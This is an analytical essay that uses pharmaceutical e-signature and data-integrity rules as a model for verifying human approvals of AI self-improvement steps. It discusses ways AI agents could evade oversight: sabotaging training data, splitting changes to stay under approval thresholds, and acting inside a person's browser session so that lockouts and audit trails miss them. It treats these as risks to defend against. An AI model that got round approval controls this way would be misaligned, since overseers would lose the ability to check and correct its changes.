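# Pharmaceutical data-integrity and electronic-signature rules as a model for AI approval records

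## The pharmaceutical rules and the question of AI approvals

Drug makers in the United States and the European Union must keep records that show who carried out, checked or approved each significant step in making a medicine, and when. Companies now keep most of those records on computers, and since the 1990s regulators have written rules that electronic records and signatures must meet before an inspector will accept them in place of ink on paper. People in the industry call the subject data integrity. Its main texts are a US regulation known as Part 11, a European document known as Annex 11, and a short test for good records known by the acronym ALCOA.

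Some proposed limits on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem of proof. They would let an AI system change itself or build its successor only after a human has approved it. An approval leaves nothing but a record, so anyone outside the company who wants to know whether it happened has to decide how far to trust that record.

### A limit that rests on approval

The best-known version of the limit comes from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.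 The first limit is that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

Later writers often widen the wording. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, state it as a ban on a system improving "itself or other AI systems". That would cover an agent that tunes a much weaker model, which the original probably would not. Both versions cover a self-improvement step, meaning a change that an AI system makes, or proposes to make, to itself or to a successor model.

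The statement has no legal force. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research group FAR AI. Later in 2024, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used a similar phrase in a list of severe risks, including replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" (quoted in *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*). The ministers did not ban any of these. Their phrase also omits the word "assistance", so a signature alone would satisfy it, whereas the Beijing scientists wanted a person to take some part in the work.

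The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, and suggested empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. These are all evidence about what a system can or will do, and none would show that a particular person approved a particular change at a particular time. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, identifies the developer's own national authorities as the audience for the demonstration, but does not close this gap. Clymer and colleagues concede that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". They also recommend that developers build tools to detect training runs that AI agents start without authorisation, and such a tool needs a trustworthy list of authorised runs.

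A further difficulty is that the Beijing wording concerns what a system is able to do. Even if people approved every recorded change, the system might still have been able to proceed without them. To meet the wording in full, a developer would need a lock that blocks each change until it is approved, and a record of the approval. The pharmaceutical rules include some requirements of each kind.

### Good manufacturing practice and the adulterated medicine

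Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the legally required standards for making and testing medicines. American texts call it CGMP, where the "C" stands for "current". The standards exist because inspecting a finished medicine cannot ensure its quality. Most laboratory tests destroy the tablet being tested, so a manufacturer tests a small sample and sells the rest. Confidence in the rest depends on knowing that the factory made the whole batch the same way, with the right ingredients, on clean equipment. Almost all the evidence for that is in records.

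US regulations require every drug manufacturer to have a quality unit, a group with the authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished products. Its staff review the production records of each batch before the company releases it and can block its release, so the people under pressure to ship the batch do not make the final decision.

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls used to produce it did not conform to current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). Sound record-keeping is part of CGMP, so a batch with unreliable records can be legally adulterated even if nothing is chemically wrong with it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces CGMP through inspections, public warning letters and other tools.

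By the late 2010s, FDA inspectors were finding more and more failures of this kind. The agency responded with *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of questions and answers for industry. The FDA wrote there that it expects all data to be reliable and accurate, but it lets companies choose their own methods according to the risks they face.

The adulteration principle would be severe if applied to AI. A regulator could reject a model because its developer could not document the approval of a change to its training, without showing that the change did any harm. That fits the Beijing signatories' view of where the burden of proof lies. But a developer could also lose the use of a harmless and very expensive model over bad paperwork, and a legislature would have to want that result before copying the rule.

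### Part 11

The FDA published its rule on electronic records and signatures, Title 21, Part 11 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, on 20 March 1997, and it took effect that August. *Part 11* is binding law. It sets out the conditions under which the agency will treat electronic records and signatures as trustworthy, reliable and generally equivalent to paper ones.

Part 11 is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it creates almost no duty to keep or sign records. It covers electronic records that another FDA regulation (known in the industry as a "predicate rule") already requires, and records that companies submit to the agency. It does not cover paper records sent electronically. The FDA has since exempted several groups of food records, and in 2003 it announced that it would interpret the rule's scope narrowly.

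The FDA defines an electronic signature broadly, as any computer mark that a person adopts as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten signature, so a typed user name and password can qualify. A digital signature is an electronic signature computed with cryptography so that a reader can verify who signed and that the content has not changed since. The FDA mentions digital signatures only for "open" systems, where the people responsible for the records do not control access, and even there only as circumstances require. In a "closed" system, where those people do control access, a company can comply without any cryptographic signature. An AI company's internal approval software would normally be a closed system.

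The controls are meant to keep records authentic and unaltered, and to ensure that the signer "cannot readily repudiate the signed record as not genuine", that is, cannot easily deny the signature later. To prevent such denials, the FDA requires each company to certify to it, with a handwritten signature, that the company's electronic signatures are meant to be as binding as handwritten ones. The agency may also inspect the records and the computer systems that hold them, including the systems' software and documentation.

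Rules with this aim protect the regulator and the employer against an employee who later denies having signed. They do much less when the signer and the employer have agreed on a false story, since neither wants to deny the signature. At an AI company under commercial pressure to start a training run, such an agreement seems at least as likely as an employee's denial.

### Annex 11 and its unfinished revision

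Annex 11 of the European Union's GMP guide, which is Volume 4 of EudraLex, covers computerised systems. The current version, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), took effect on 30 June 2011. Under one of its seventeen clauses, an electronic signature should have the same effect as a handwritten one "within the boundaries of the company", stay permanently linked to its record, and include the time and date of signing. Under another, only a Qualified Person, the named expert who must certify each batch under EU law, may electronically sign the release of a batch for sale.

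The annex is guidance, which the Commission describes as an aid to interpreting the binding GMP principles in EU directives. An American company "shall" keep an audit trail (a computer-generated history of who created, changed or deleted a record), while for a European company "consideration should be given" to building one, depending on risk. In practice the difference is smaller than this wording suggests, because European inspectors use the guide to interpret the binding principles, and a company that departs from it has to show that its own method works equally well.

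Its reach extends well beyond Europe. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a non-binding arrangement among national medicines inspectorates with 57 participating authorities at the start of 2026, maintains a parallel guide. Health Canada's *Annex 11 to the good manufacturing practices guide* explains that Canada took its national version from the PIC/S guide.

A much longer replacement, 19 pages in draft, is in preparation. The revision began with a concept paper in 2022, according to *Annex 11 Draft* (2025), an early analysis of the new text. Regulators published the full draft on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes tighter controls on audit trails, electronic signatures,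 system security and outside suppliers. Regulators also released drafts of a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on the use of AI in making medicines at the same time.

In April 2026, the drafting group had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to work through, according to Paris (2026), who reported from an industry conference in *European GMP Regulations*. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for delivering a final text to the Commission, which then has to publish it. By mid-November, PIC/S had announced only one revision of the shared guide that year, to an unrelated annex on retained samples, and that revision came into force three months after the Commission published it. Annex 22 was also still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft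 Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In early December 2026, inspectors therefore still apply the 2011 text of Annex 11, and the draft is best read as evidence of where regulators think that text fell short.

### ALCOA

The third text is only an acronym, ALCOA. Stan Woollen spent 15 years as an FDA investigator in the Washington area before he moved to the agency's Office of Enforcement in the early 1990s. About a year later his superior retired early, and Woollen had to take over his public talks. He disliked public speaking and used acronyms to remember his points. Woollen (2010) recalls in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* that he ran out of room on a slide one day and typed in the aluminium company's name as a reminder to himself. An audience member asked what the government jargon meant, others kept asking, and the word stuck.

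ALCOA stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Woollen credited the ideas to older FDA regulations, above all the 1978 good laboratory practice rules for safety studies outside the clinic. A single paragraph of those rules contains nearly all of the ideas, though it only implies accuracy. Regulators and industry later added complete, consistent, enduring and available to form "ALCOA+", and then traceable to form "ALCOA++". The examples below all concern a technician who weighs an ingredient.

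| Quality | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who made it and where the data came from | The entry carries the technician's initials and the number of the balance |
| Legible | People can read it, including anything since corrected | A crossed-out weight is still readable under the line |
| Contemporaneous | Its author made it at the time of the event | The technician writes the weight down at the balance, before the next task |
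| Original | It is the first recording, or a certified copy | The company keeps the balance's own printout |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | The entry reads 50.2 grams because the balance showed 50.2 grams |
| Complete | Nothing is missing, failures included | The file holds the spoiled first weighing as well as the repeat |
| Consistent | Entries agree and follow in order | The weighing has an earlier time than the mixing that used the material |
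| Enduring | It lasts as long as the law requires | The entry is in a bound logbook, not on a loose slip |
| Available | Reviewers can get it when they need it | An inspector who asks for the entry two years later receives it |
| Traceable | A reader can follow its whole history | A corrected weight leads back to the first figure, the person who changed it and the reason |

ALCOA is not legally binding by itself, and the word appears in neither Part 11 nor the 2011 Annex 11. Its force comes from the regulations that Woollen was summarising. Its current form is also unsettled. ISPE, an industry engineering society, complained in its *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems* that two documents were inconsistent and asked the regulators to write "ALCOA++" into the annex.

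The test fits approvals less neatly than it fits measurements. Woollen was thinking of observations, which a person makes and then writes down, so a delay of five minutes matters little. For an approval, the order of events matters more than promptness. If a researcher must approve a change before a run starts, an approval recorded five minutes after the start is fairly prompt but still proves a violation. "Accurate" also changes meaning, because a recorded weight is accurate if it agrees with the balance, while the accuracy of an approval would depend on the signer's state of mind, specifically whether he or she understood the change and decided to allow it.

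### A change to a training run

Suppose an AI company is training a model to succeed the one that powers its AI agents, and one of those agents is working on the training run. The agent proposes replacing part of the training data with examples it wrote itself, and it edits the run's configuration file to match. Company policy requires a named researcher to approve such a change first. The researcher opens the request in the company's internal approval system and approves it at 09:40. The run starts at 10:00. The system stores the researcher's name, the time of approval and the word "approved".

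The change is a self-improvement step, since the agent is helping to make a system of similar or greater abilities. There are also reasons for a person to review it. Clymer and colleagues warn that an agent with bad goals might sabotage automated AI research by producing large amounts of synthetic training data and planting dangerous knowledge or goals in it. They also warn that agents could subtly compromise a developer's own servers, and the approval system runs on those servers.

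On its face the stored line is a respectable record. It has the three things that must accompany an electronic signature under Part 11, which are the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature. Now suppose that an inspector from outside the company reads it six months later. Every item in it came from a machine that the company controls, and perhaps from one that the agent could write to. Before asking anything else, the inspector would want to know whether the rules required a signed approval for this change, and who had decided that. After that, the doubts are much the ones that drug inspectors have learned to raise:

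- Who approved it? The researcher may have pressed the button, or a colleague may have used the researcher's login, or the agent may have done so.
- When? Someone could have entered the approval at 10:30 and given it an earlier time.
- What did the researcher approve? The configuration file that ran at 10:00 may differ from the one on the screen at 09:40.
- What is missing? The file may lack a refusal from the day before, or a second change that nobody submitted for approval.
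- Did the researcher review the change? A person can approve several thousand lines of data and settings without reading any of them.
- Who checks the answers, how often, and with what access to records that the company did not write?

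## Which steps need a signed approval

An inspector at a drug factory has to check the predicate rules to find out whether a step needed a signature, because Part 11 doesn't list the steps that people must sign. For finished medicines, the main list is in Part 211 of the same title of the Code. Most of Part 211 dates from 1978, when people signed in ink. An AI law that copied only Part 11 would not require anyone to approve anything until somebody wrote a list of the steps that need approval.

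### Signed steps in the American rules

The current text of Part 211, the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, is strictest about the master production record, the recipe that every batch of a product must follow. One person must prepare, date and sign it, and a second must independently check, date and sign it. The regulation specifies a full handwritten signature. When the FDA issued the final Part 11 rule in 1997, it announced that an electronic signature meeting the rule's requirements would count as a full handwritten one.

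Each batch gets its own record, which includes a checked and signed copy of the master record. For every "significant step", the batch record must identify who performed it and who supervised or checked it. Part 211 does not define a significant step, so companies have to decide some of these steps themselves.

Some steps always need a second person. Before a worker adds an ingredient to a batch, somebody must check that the weight is right and that the quality unit has released the ingredient for use. Somebody else must verify the addition itself. In the laboratory, the analyst initials or signs each test. Another person then signs to show that they have reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with the standards.

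The quality unit must review each batch's records before release. The quality unit and the departments concerned must also approve the written production procedures and any change to them.

If a machine weighs or adds an ingredient, it replaces the worker who would have done that step, but one person must still check that the machine did it properly. The FDA wrote this into the rules in 2008, describing it as its long-standing interpretation. The company must also test the machine routinely under a written programme.

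### The Qualified Person

European law requires a named individual to give the final approval. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a Qualified Person must certify in a register that each production batch satisfies the legal requirements, and the register must stay available to the authorities for at least five years. The national authority must register or approve the Qualified Person, depending on the country, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*. The regulator therefore knows who the signer is before that person certifies a batch.

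The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the GMP guide that covers batch release, requires the Qualified Person to ensure only three things personally: that the company's manufacturing licence permits the certification, that any extra national duties have been met, and that the certification is entered in the register. The annex lists 21 further points, including that all records are complete and that someone has evaluated the effect of any change to manufacturing or testing. The Qualified Person is responsible for these too, but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside parties, as long as he or she has continuing assurance that it is safe to rely on them.

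The final signature is therefore mostly a personal acceptance of responsibility for other people's checks. It still matters because the batch stays in quarantine until the Qualified Person has certified it. The company needs safeguards against early release, such as physical separation or a validated computer system. The Beijing limit would also require both a record of approval and a control that blocks the step until approval is given.

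Under the annex, a Qualified Person may also consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation from the approved process if the materials and product still meet their registered specifications and an investigation concludes that the deviation's effect is negligible.

### How the FDA narrowed Part 11

The drug industry had asked for Part 11. But *The Paperless Chase* (Pharmaceutical Manufacturing, 2003) reports that the industry increasingly saw the rule as "another $100 million headache". One reason was that many people read the rule as covering almost any computer record, including records on systems older than the rule.

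The published cost figures are forecasts, and they are hard to reconcile. Martin's *Part 11 Moves the Focus of Regulatory Compliance Beyond the Manufacturing Operation* cited an AMR Research study in which manufacturers expected to spend $100 million to $250 million per company. Some thought compliance would cost more than preparing their computers for the year 2000. The CenterWatch Monthly (2002) estimated the cost to the whole industry at $5 billion, which at AMR's rates would cover only 20 to 50 companies. Analysts cited in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing's *21 CFR Part 11 Compliance Roadmap* (2013) gave a range of $5 million to $400 million, depending on a company's size and existing systems. FDAnews reported that PhRMA, the main US trade association, urged the FDA to withdraw or shorten the rule. The FDA replied that the benefits "significantly offset" the costs, according to the Pink Sheet's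 *Electronic Signature Rule Costs Offset By Efficiencies, FDA Tells PhRMA*.

In August 2003, the FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, usually called by its subtitle "Scope and Application", announced "enforcement discretion", meaning that the agency did not intend to act on certain violations. The discretion covers Part 11's own requirements for validation (testing that shows a system is fit for its job), audit trails, record retention and copies for inspectors. It also covers every Part 11 requirement for systems that were running before 20 August 1997, if they have always met the predicate rules and the company has documented that they are fit for use.

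The requirements for signatures, limits on who may use a system, and written policies holding people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures all stayed in force. Predicate rules also remained fully enforceable. Part 211 often requires an approval without mentioning a signature. If someone documents such an approval with an electronic signature, the FDA counts it as a Part 11 signature.

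The guidance also narrowed the scope of the rule. If a company prints its records and works from the paper, Part 11 generally does not apply. But if staff rely on the version on the screen, the FDA may treat that version as the record, regardless of the company's procedures. The agency recommended that companies decide in advance which version they will rely on for each required record, and write the decision down.

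In its *Citizen Petition* (2004), the Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 asked the FDA to revoke the rule, although it had welcomed the draft of the risk-based approach a year earlier. According to the Pink Sheet's *Part 11 Is "Unnecessarily Burdensome" And Should Be Revoked*, the coalition argued that existing law and the predicate rules were enough. That argument is fair for the duty to sign but weaker for what makes an electronic signature believable, since Part 211 covers computers in a few general sentences and doesn't mention passwords. The FDA had said it expected to revise the rule, but most of the text in the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations still dates from March 1997.

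### The same dispute over Annex 11

European regulators now face similar complaints about the draft Annex 11, which drew roughly 2,900 comments. ISPE's submission asks for the annex to state what companies must achieve and leave the methods to industry guidance. It would replace eight draft clauses on electronic signatures with one paragraph, although that paragraph still prescribes a specific method (a password or biometric check) for each further signature in a session. ISPE also asked regulators to restore the requirement for an up-to-date inventory of relevant systems, which is in the 2011 annex but missing from the draft.

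ISPE's objection to requiring approval of test scripts matters more for deciding which steps need approval. The draft would make companies approve test scripts for a computer system before running them. ISPE replied that this would prevent automated testing and exploratory testing, in which testers decide what to try as they go. It argued that scripts don't need their own approval if competent people write them under an approved plan.

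The drafting group expected to finish reviewing the comments over the summer of 2026, according to Paris. The draft already ties several duties to risk. Passages quoted by ISPE would make password rules, and how often user accounts are reviewed, proportionate to the risks and consequences of unauthorised changes. After many commenters on the draft Annex 22, which covers AI, objected to banning particular technologies outright, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned a workshop for June 2026 on whether a risk-based framework with guardrails could deal with generative AI.

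A risk-based rule takes less work to follow, but which steps need a signature then depends on a risk assessment that the company writes. Drug makers and inspectors have decades of experience with how batches go wrong. Nobody has a comparable record of which changes to a training run matter, so an AI company's risk assessment would deserve less trust.

### What counts as meaningful approval of AI changes

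The Beijing limit could serve as a predicate rule for AI, but it is only one sentence and does not distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Taken literally, it would cover any adjustment an agent made that slightly improved its successor. Clymer and colleagues discussed the limit at a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They left the criteria for meaningful human approval open and instead proposed two thresholds, with safeguards that developers should have in place before reaching each one.

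A laboratory reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. The test is whether losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power.

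The second threshold is reached when agents could rapidly, for example within a year, improve themselves or other systems enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This applies only if they could do so with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Before agents reach this threshold, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and have security strong enough to prevent the theft of critical software.

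Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they would make poor triggers for a signature. A laboratory is unlikely to stop using its agents just to measure what it loses without them. The thresholds also describe a whole laboratory or a level of capability, while an approver has to consider one change at a time.

Their first recommendation is more useful. Developers should understand how their models are developed as well as know the facts, and should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. For approvals, the signer would need to understand how the change could affect safety, without depending on the agent's own account of it. The details that matter in the recommendation are training processes, safety measures and the experiments that evaluate risk, so changes to any of those are natural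 candidates for the list.

The possibility that an agent could try to subvert oversight also counts against borrowing the drug rules' allowance for automation, with the agent as the machine and one researcher as the checker. A company can use routine tests to show that a scale weighs correctly. But Clymer and colleagues want oversight that would hold up even if an agent tried to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

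### A week of changes at an AI laboratory

Suppose the company in the training-change example has to sort five changes that its agents propose in one week. One changes the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model. Another adds a new reward signal, the score that training teaches the model to increase.

| Change | Signed approval beforehand? | Nearest drug rule |
|---|---|---|
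| Monday: correct a spelling mistake in a comment in the training code | No, the ordinary change log is enough | None |
| Tuesday: lower the learning rate | Not if the new value is within a range in the signed plan for the run | Work within an approved procedure, with any deviation recorded and justified |
| Wednesday: replace part of the training data with examples the agent wrote | Yes, by the researcher and by someone outside the team | Change to a written production procedure |
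| Thursday: add a new reward signal | Yes, by the researcher and by someone outside the team | Change to a written production procedure |
| Friday: start training the successor model | Yes, by a named person who can refuse, with the computers locked until then | Certification by a Qualified Person |

Wednesday's change is the one the researcher approved at 09:40 in the training-change example. Under Part 211, the quality unit would also have to approve a change of procedure, so that record is one approval short. Tuesday's entry follows ISPE's argument about test scripts, in which the plan is signed and whoever does the work is free to act within it.

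The agent should not decide which row a change belongs in. A one-character correction to a comment doesn't affect the run, but a one-character correction to a file path could load a different dataset. The company could use a program outside the agent's control to check whether an edit alters anything the run uses and, if it does, send the change to a person.

Scoring schemes also need care, because low marks on other factors can offset a high risk. *The Risk-Based Electronic Signature Decision Framework*, a practitioner's guide for drug companies, rates six factors from high to low, including legal requirement, risk to data, ease of use and business value, and adds up the points to a maximum of 18. Suppose high counts as three points and low as one. Thursday's reward signal could get three points each for risk and for how critical the process is, but only one for each of the other four factors,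 because no law requires the signature and signing is awkward. The total would be 10, and the guide treats scores from 9 to 11 as "optional".

### When the list is too long or too short

If the company required a signature for everything, its agents might submit 300 changes in the week, nearly all of them like Monday's. The researcher would soon be approving them without reading them. Thursday's approval would be one of 300 identical lines, and an inspector could not tell whether it had received more thought than the others. Requiring too many signatures could also lead people to avoid the rule. In Part 11's early years, critics told the FDA that broad readings of the rule were discouraging the use of electronic technology, and a company could avoid it by working on paper. Similarly, if experiments were exempt from approval, researchers with a deadline could avoid the signature by calling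 a training run an experiment.

If the company requires a signature only for Friday's launch, an agent could change the reward signal of the run in progress on Saturday, and the launch approval would still look valid. An agent could also stay under a limit by splitting a change. If the company requires approval for replacing more than 2% of the training data, ten replacements of 1% each would pass unsigned. Measuring every change against the last signed version would be safer.

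If the list of steps that need a signed approval is too short, the quality unit's review of the full batch record offers some protection, because it also covers steps that nobody approved individually. An AI company could similarly hold back a finished model until someone outside the team had reviewed all the changes to its training together. That review would come too late to prevent an unapproved self-improvement step, but it could still stop the company from using the result.

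Any list will also miss types of change that nobody foresaw. For example, an agent might alter the test that decides which saved version of the model to keep, without changing the data or the reward signal. The company could require a signature for every unlisted type of change until someone outside the team has classified it. That would slow down the most novel work, where reviewers would also have the least experience.

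## Proving who signed

An inspector must be able to tell who signed each step that requires a signature. A typed name gives no evidence of this, unlike handwriting, which gives some, so the identity rules in Part 11 are meant to ensure in advance that only one person could have produced each electronic signature. Most of these rules are in the last subpart of Part 11, which the Code of Federal Regulations formally titles *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997). The FDA kept the identity rules in force when it relaxed other parts of the regulation in 2003.

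### Issuing, using and losing a signature

A company must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature or any element of one, such as a user name. The FDA doesn't prescribe a method. Every later control depends on this check, because if somebody obtains an account under an invented name, the system will attribute their signatures to a person who does not exist.

Each signature must belong to one individual, and the company may never reuse or reassign it. Suppose an analyst with the user name "jsmith" leaves and a new analyst, also J. Smith, takes over the user name. Both analysts' records would carry the same signature, and an inspector would have to check employment dates to tell them apart.

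A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two distinct components, such as an identification code and a password. Colleagues can often guess a user name from an email address, so the pair is little more secure than the password alone. Biometric signatures rely on a measurable physical feature or repeatable action, and the company must design them so that only the owner can use them.

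The rule is lighter for people who sign many entries in one sitting. A supervisor who signs twenty entries during a single, continuous period of access must enter both user name and password for the first, but only the password for the other nineteen, because a component used alone must be one that only the supervisor can use. If the supervisor logs out and comes back later, the next signature requires both again.

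The company must also run the system so that nobody can use another person's signature without somebody else's help. A secret password is enough to stop most colleagues, who would need its owner to cooperate. But an IT administrator who can reset a password and read the new one could log in as the employee and sign alone, and a system that allows this breaks the rule even if no administrator has ever done it. The rule doesn't prevent two people from cheating together, for example when an analyst gives a colleague the password before going on holiday.

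Further rules cover the codes and passwords themselves:

- No two people may have the same combination of code and password.
- The company must periodically check, recall or revise them.
- If someone loses a card or token that carries or generates a code, the company must cancel it electronically and control the replacement strictly.
- The company must test such devices at the start and at intervals, both for faults and for tampering.
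- The system must detect attempts at unauthorised use and report them urgently to the security staff.

Speed matters after a loss, because every signature made between the loss and the cancellation is open to doubt.

Finally, the company sends the FDA a certificate, signed by hand, that its electronic signatures are legally binding. It does this once for the whole system, before or when it starts using the signatures, and the FDA can later demand further certification or testimony about a specific signature. The certificate settles a signature's legal effect but is not evidence of who typed the password.

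### Stricter identity rules in the draft Annex 11

The European Commission's draft Annex 11 would require every user to have a personal account. It classes shared accounts as "a violation of data integrity" unless they are read-only. A token or smart card would not be enough on its own if another person could use it, since it proves only that somebody has it. Users logging in to a critical system from outside the company's controlled area would need multifactor authentication, which combines two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone.

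The draft would require signers who are already logged in to authenticate again in full, at least as securely as at login. For further signatures "in immediate sequence", a password or biometric check alone would be enough, but a smart card or PIN alone would not. Part 11 allows lighter authentication throughout a period of continuous access, which can last a whole morning, while the draft would allow it only when one signature directly follows another.

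The draft would also bar people who do GMP work from having administrator rights, and would limit each person's access to what the job requires. In 2018, the FDA similarly advised companies to give the administrator role to people independent of those responsible for the records' content. An analyst with administrator rights might be able to alter both a result and the settings that protect it.

Managers would have to review their employees' accounts regularly to confirm that each person still needs access and to find accounts the company forgot to change or close. Such accounts are useful to a forger because someone who has left the company is unlikely to notice a new signature in their name.

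### Shared logins in FDA letters

In its 2018 guidance, the FDA objected to shared logins because they cannot identify a unique individual, and the GMP rules require companies to be able to attribute changes to records to a specific person. The agency accepts shared accounts that can only view data. It does not accept them for a second person's review of a record, even though the reviewer may change nothing, because someone has to be accountable for the review.

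Biochem Laboratories, a contract testing laboratory in New Jersey, is an early example. FDA inspectors visited it in May 2011 (Taylor 2012, *FDA hits lab with warning letter for using one login*), and the agency sent a warning letter the following February. "All employees in your firm used the same username and password," the FDA wrote (quoted in Gaffney 2012, *FDA To Contract Laboratory*). The laboratory also had not documented changes to its software or stored data. So nobody could establish from the computer records who had run a test or whether somebody had altered the result afterwards.

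Within days of the inspection, Biochem promised to give each technician a user name and password. The FDA found this inadequate because the company gave no timetable and did not describe changes to its written procedures. The company also did not say whether it would add audit trails, according to Fierce Biotech's *Feds say contract testing lab's protocols damaged data integrity*. The new passwords would identify technicians in future records but not in older ones.

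Thirteen years after that letter, the FDA's *Persōn & Covey, Inc* (2025), a warning letter to a maker of skin and hair products, described much the same practice. Laboratory staff shared a password for Windows and for a piece of laboratory software, so the login could not show who had run a test or changed a setting. The software's only user type was "System Administrator", so it also could not separate the people who ran tests from the people who controlled the software. Nobody independently reviewed the audit trails, though a review would have helped little if every entry named the administrator.

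The FDA found that one lot of an antiperspirant ingredient mixture at Persōn & Covey had failed the same test four times before the company released it on a passing result, and that the quality unit had not investigated the failures. The agency did not allege that anyone had used the shared password to falsify a result. With personal logins, though, an investigator could at least have known whom to ask about each test. The company replied that it had never had a formal procedure for data integrity. The agency ordered a comprehensive investigation of inaccurate records to find out how far the problem extended.

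The same letter describes an approval that was defective even though the names were known. In November 2021, quality assurance and quality control approved the destruction of a batch of sunscreen that had failed a test. Four months later the company reworked the batch and then released it, and the quality assurance managers had no part in the decision to save it. Part 11 requires "authority checks" for this reason. The system has to establish who is signing and whether that person may sign that particular record.

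It can be unclear who changed a record even when staff don't share passwords. The FDA's warning letter *Genzyme Ireland Limited* (2026) reports that updates to records at a Sanofi site in Waterford, which makes biological medicines, "were not always traceable or attributable to a specific person". The letter doesn't report a shared login or explain why the names were missing. Quality control staff had also noted their reviews of laboratory records on unofficial checklists and then thrown the checklists away, which destroyed evidence of the reviews.

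The Waterford inspectors compared the logbooks for air and surface monitoring in the cleanrooms with door records of when the staff who took the samples had entered and left, and found that the two did not always match. Door records can show that a person was not in the room, although they cannot prove that someone who was there took a sample.

When Genzyme described its control of data as "robust", the FDA answered that the violations had happened despite those controls, so the programme was not working as the company had represented it. The agency also saw too little evidence that the failures were confined to the instruments and records that inspectors had examined.

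In the Genzyme and Persōn & Covey letters, and in its 2018 answer on shared logins, the FDA relied on the GMP regulations rather than Part 11. Those regulations already require records to identify who did the work, so a company with a shared password breaks them whether or not it uses electronic signatures. An AI law could work the same way if the duty to obtain approval included a duty to identify the approver. If lawmakers left identification to a separate technical standard, the requirement could be lost if that standard were later relaxed.

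### Credentials, people and agents

A login proves that someone or something entered the right credential. Drug regulators can usually treat this as proof that a particular person signed, provided that people keep their passwords secret, because software is unlikely to be entering credentials in a drug factory. At an AI company, software can also enter credentials, so a login is weaker evidence of who signed.

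Companies routinely create service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. A program that makes nightly backups, for example, needs to log in without an engineer present. Its credential is usually a long secret key in a file or a protected store, and several engineers may be able to read it. A service account is therefore a shared login, and its name in a log does not identify who started the program or changed its instructions. It could not sign anything under Part 11, which requires each signature to belong to an individual.

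Giving each AI agent its own service account is better than letting it use an employee's account, because the log then at least separates the agents' actions from the employees'. The company can let the agents' accounts propose changes and read approvals, but not grant approvals. It can also record one employee as responsible for each agent.

Employees often run agents on their own computers with their own permissions because it is convenient. After a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a token, a piece of data that stands in for the password until it expires. Any program that can read the token or operate the browser can then act as that person. The website receives valid requests from the employee's account and computer, and logs them under the employee's name.

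Several of the draft Annex 11 controls would not detect an agent acting in a person's logged-in session. The draft requires systems to lock an account after repeated failed logins, but the agent never has to log in. It also requires an automatic logout after a period of inactivity, on the assumption that a computer sits idle when its user is away, but a working agent may keep the session active all afternoon. The proposed audit trail covers "manual user interactions", but a system might record an agent's click as one of these because it cannot distinguish it from a person's.

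When a limit requires human approval, a person must make the decision, and holding an employee responsible for an agent's click does not meet that requirement. A company might argue that the agent is only a tool, so whatever it does in an employee's session is the employee's own act. Part 11 gives this argument some support, because it requires companies to have written policies that hold people responsible for actions initiated under their signatures. That may be enough for deciding whom to discipline. But Part 11 also requires that only the "genuine owners" of signatures use them, so an employee could not fix the problem by giving the agent permission.

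### What a hardware key adds

A hardware security key is a small device, often plugged into a USB port, that holds a secret and never releases it. When a website requests proof, the key uses the secret to compute an answer, and many keys do so only after someone touches a sensor on the device. Because software cannot press the sensor, an agent that has taken over a browser session, or even copied a password, cannot complete that step without a person.

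Touching a security key does not identify the person who touched it. A colleague could press a key that the researcher left in a laptop, the same weakness the European drafters saw in smart cards. A key with a fingerprint reader mostly fixes this. A PIN helps less if the researcher types it on the computer where the agent is running, because the agent might be able to capture it.

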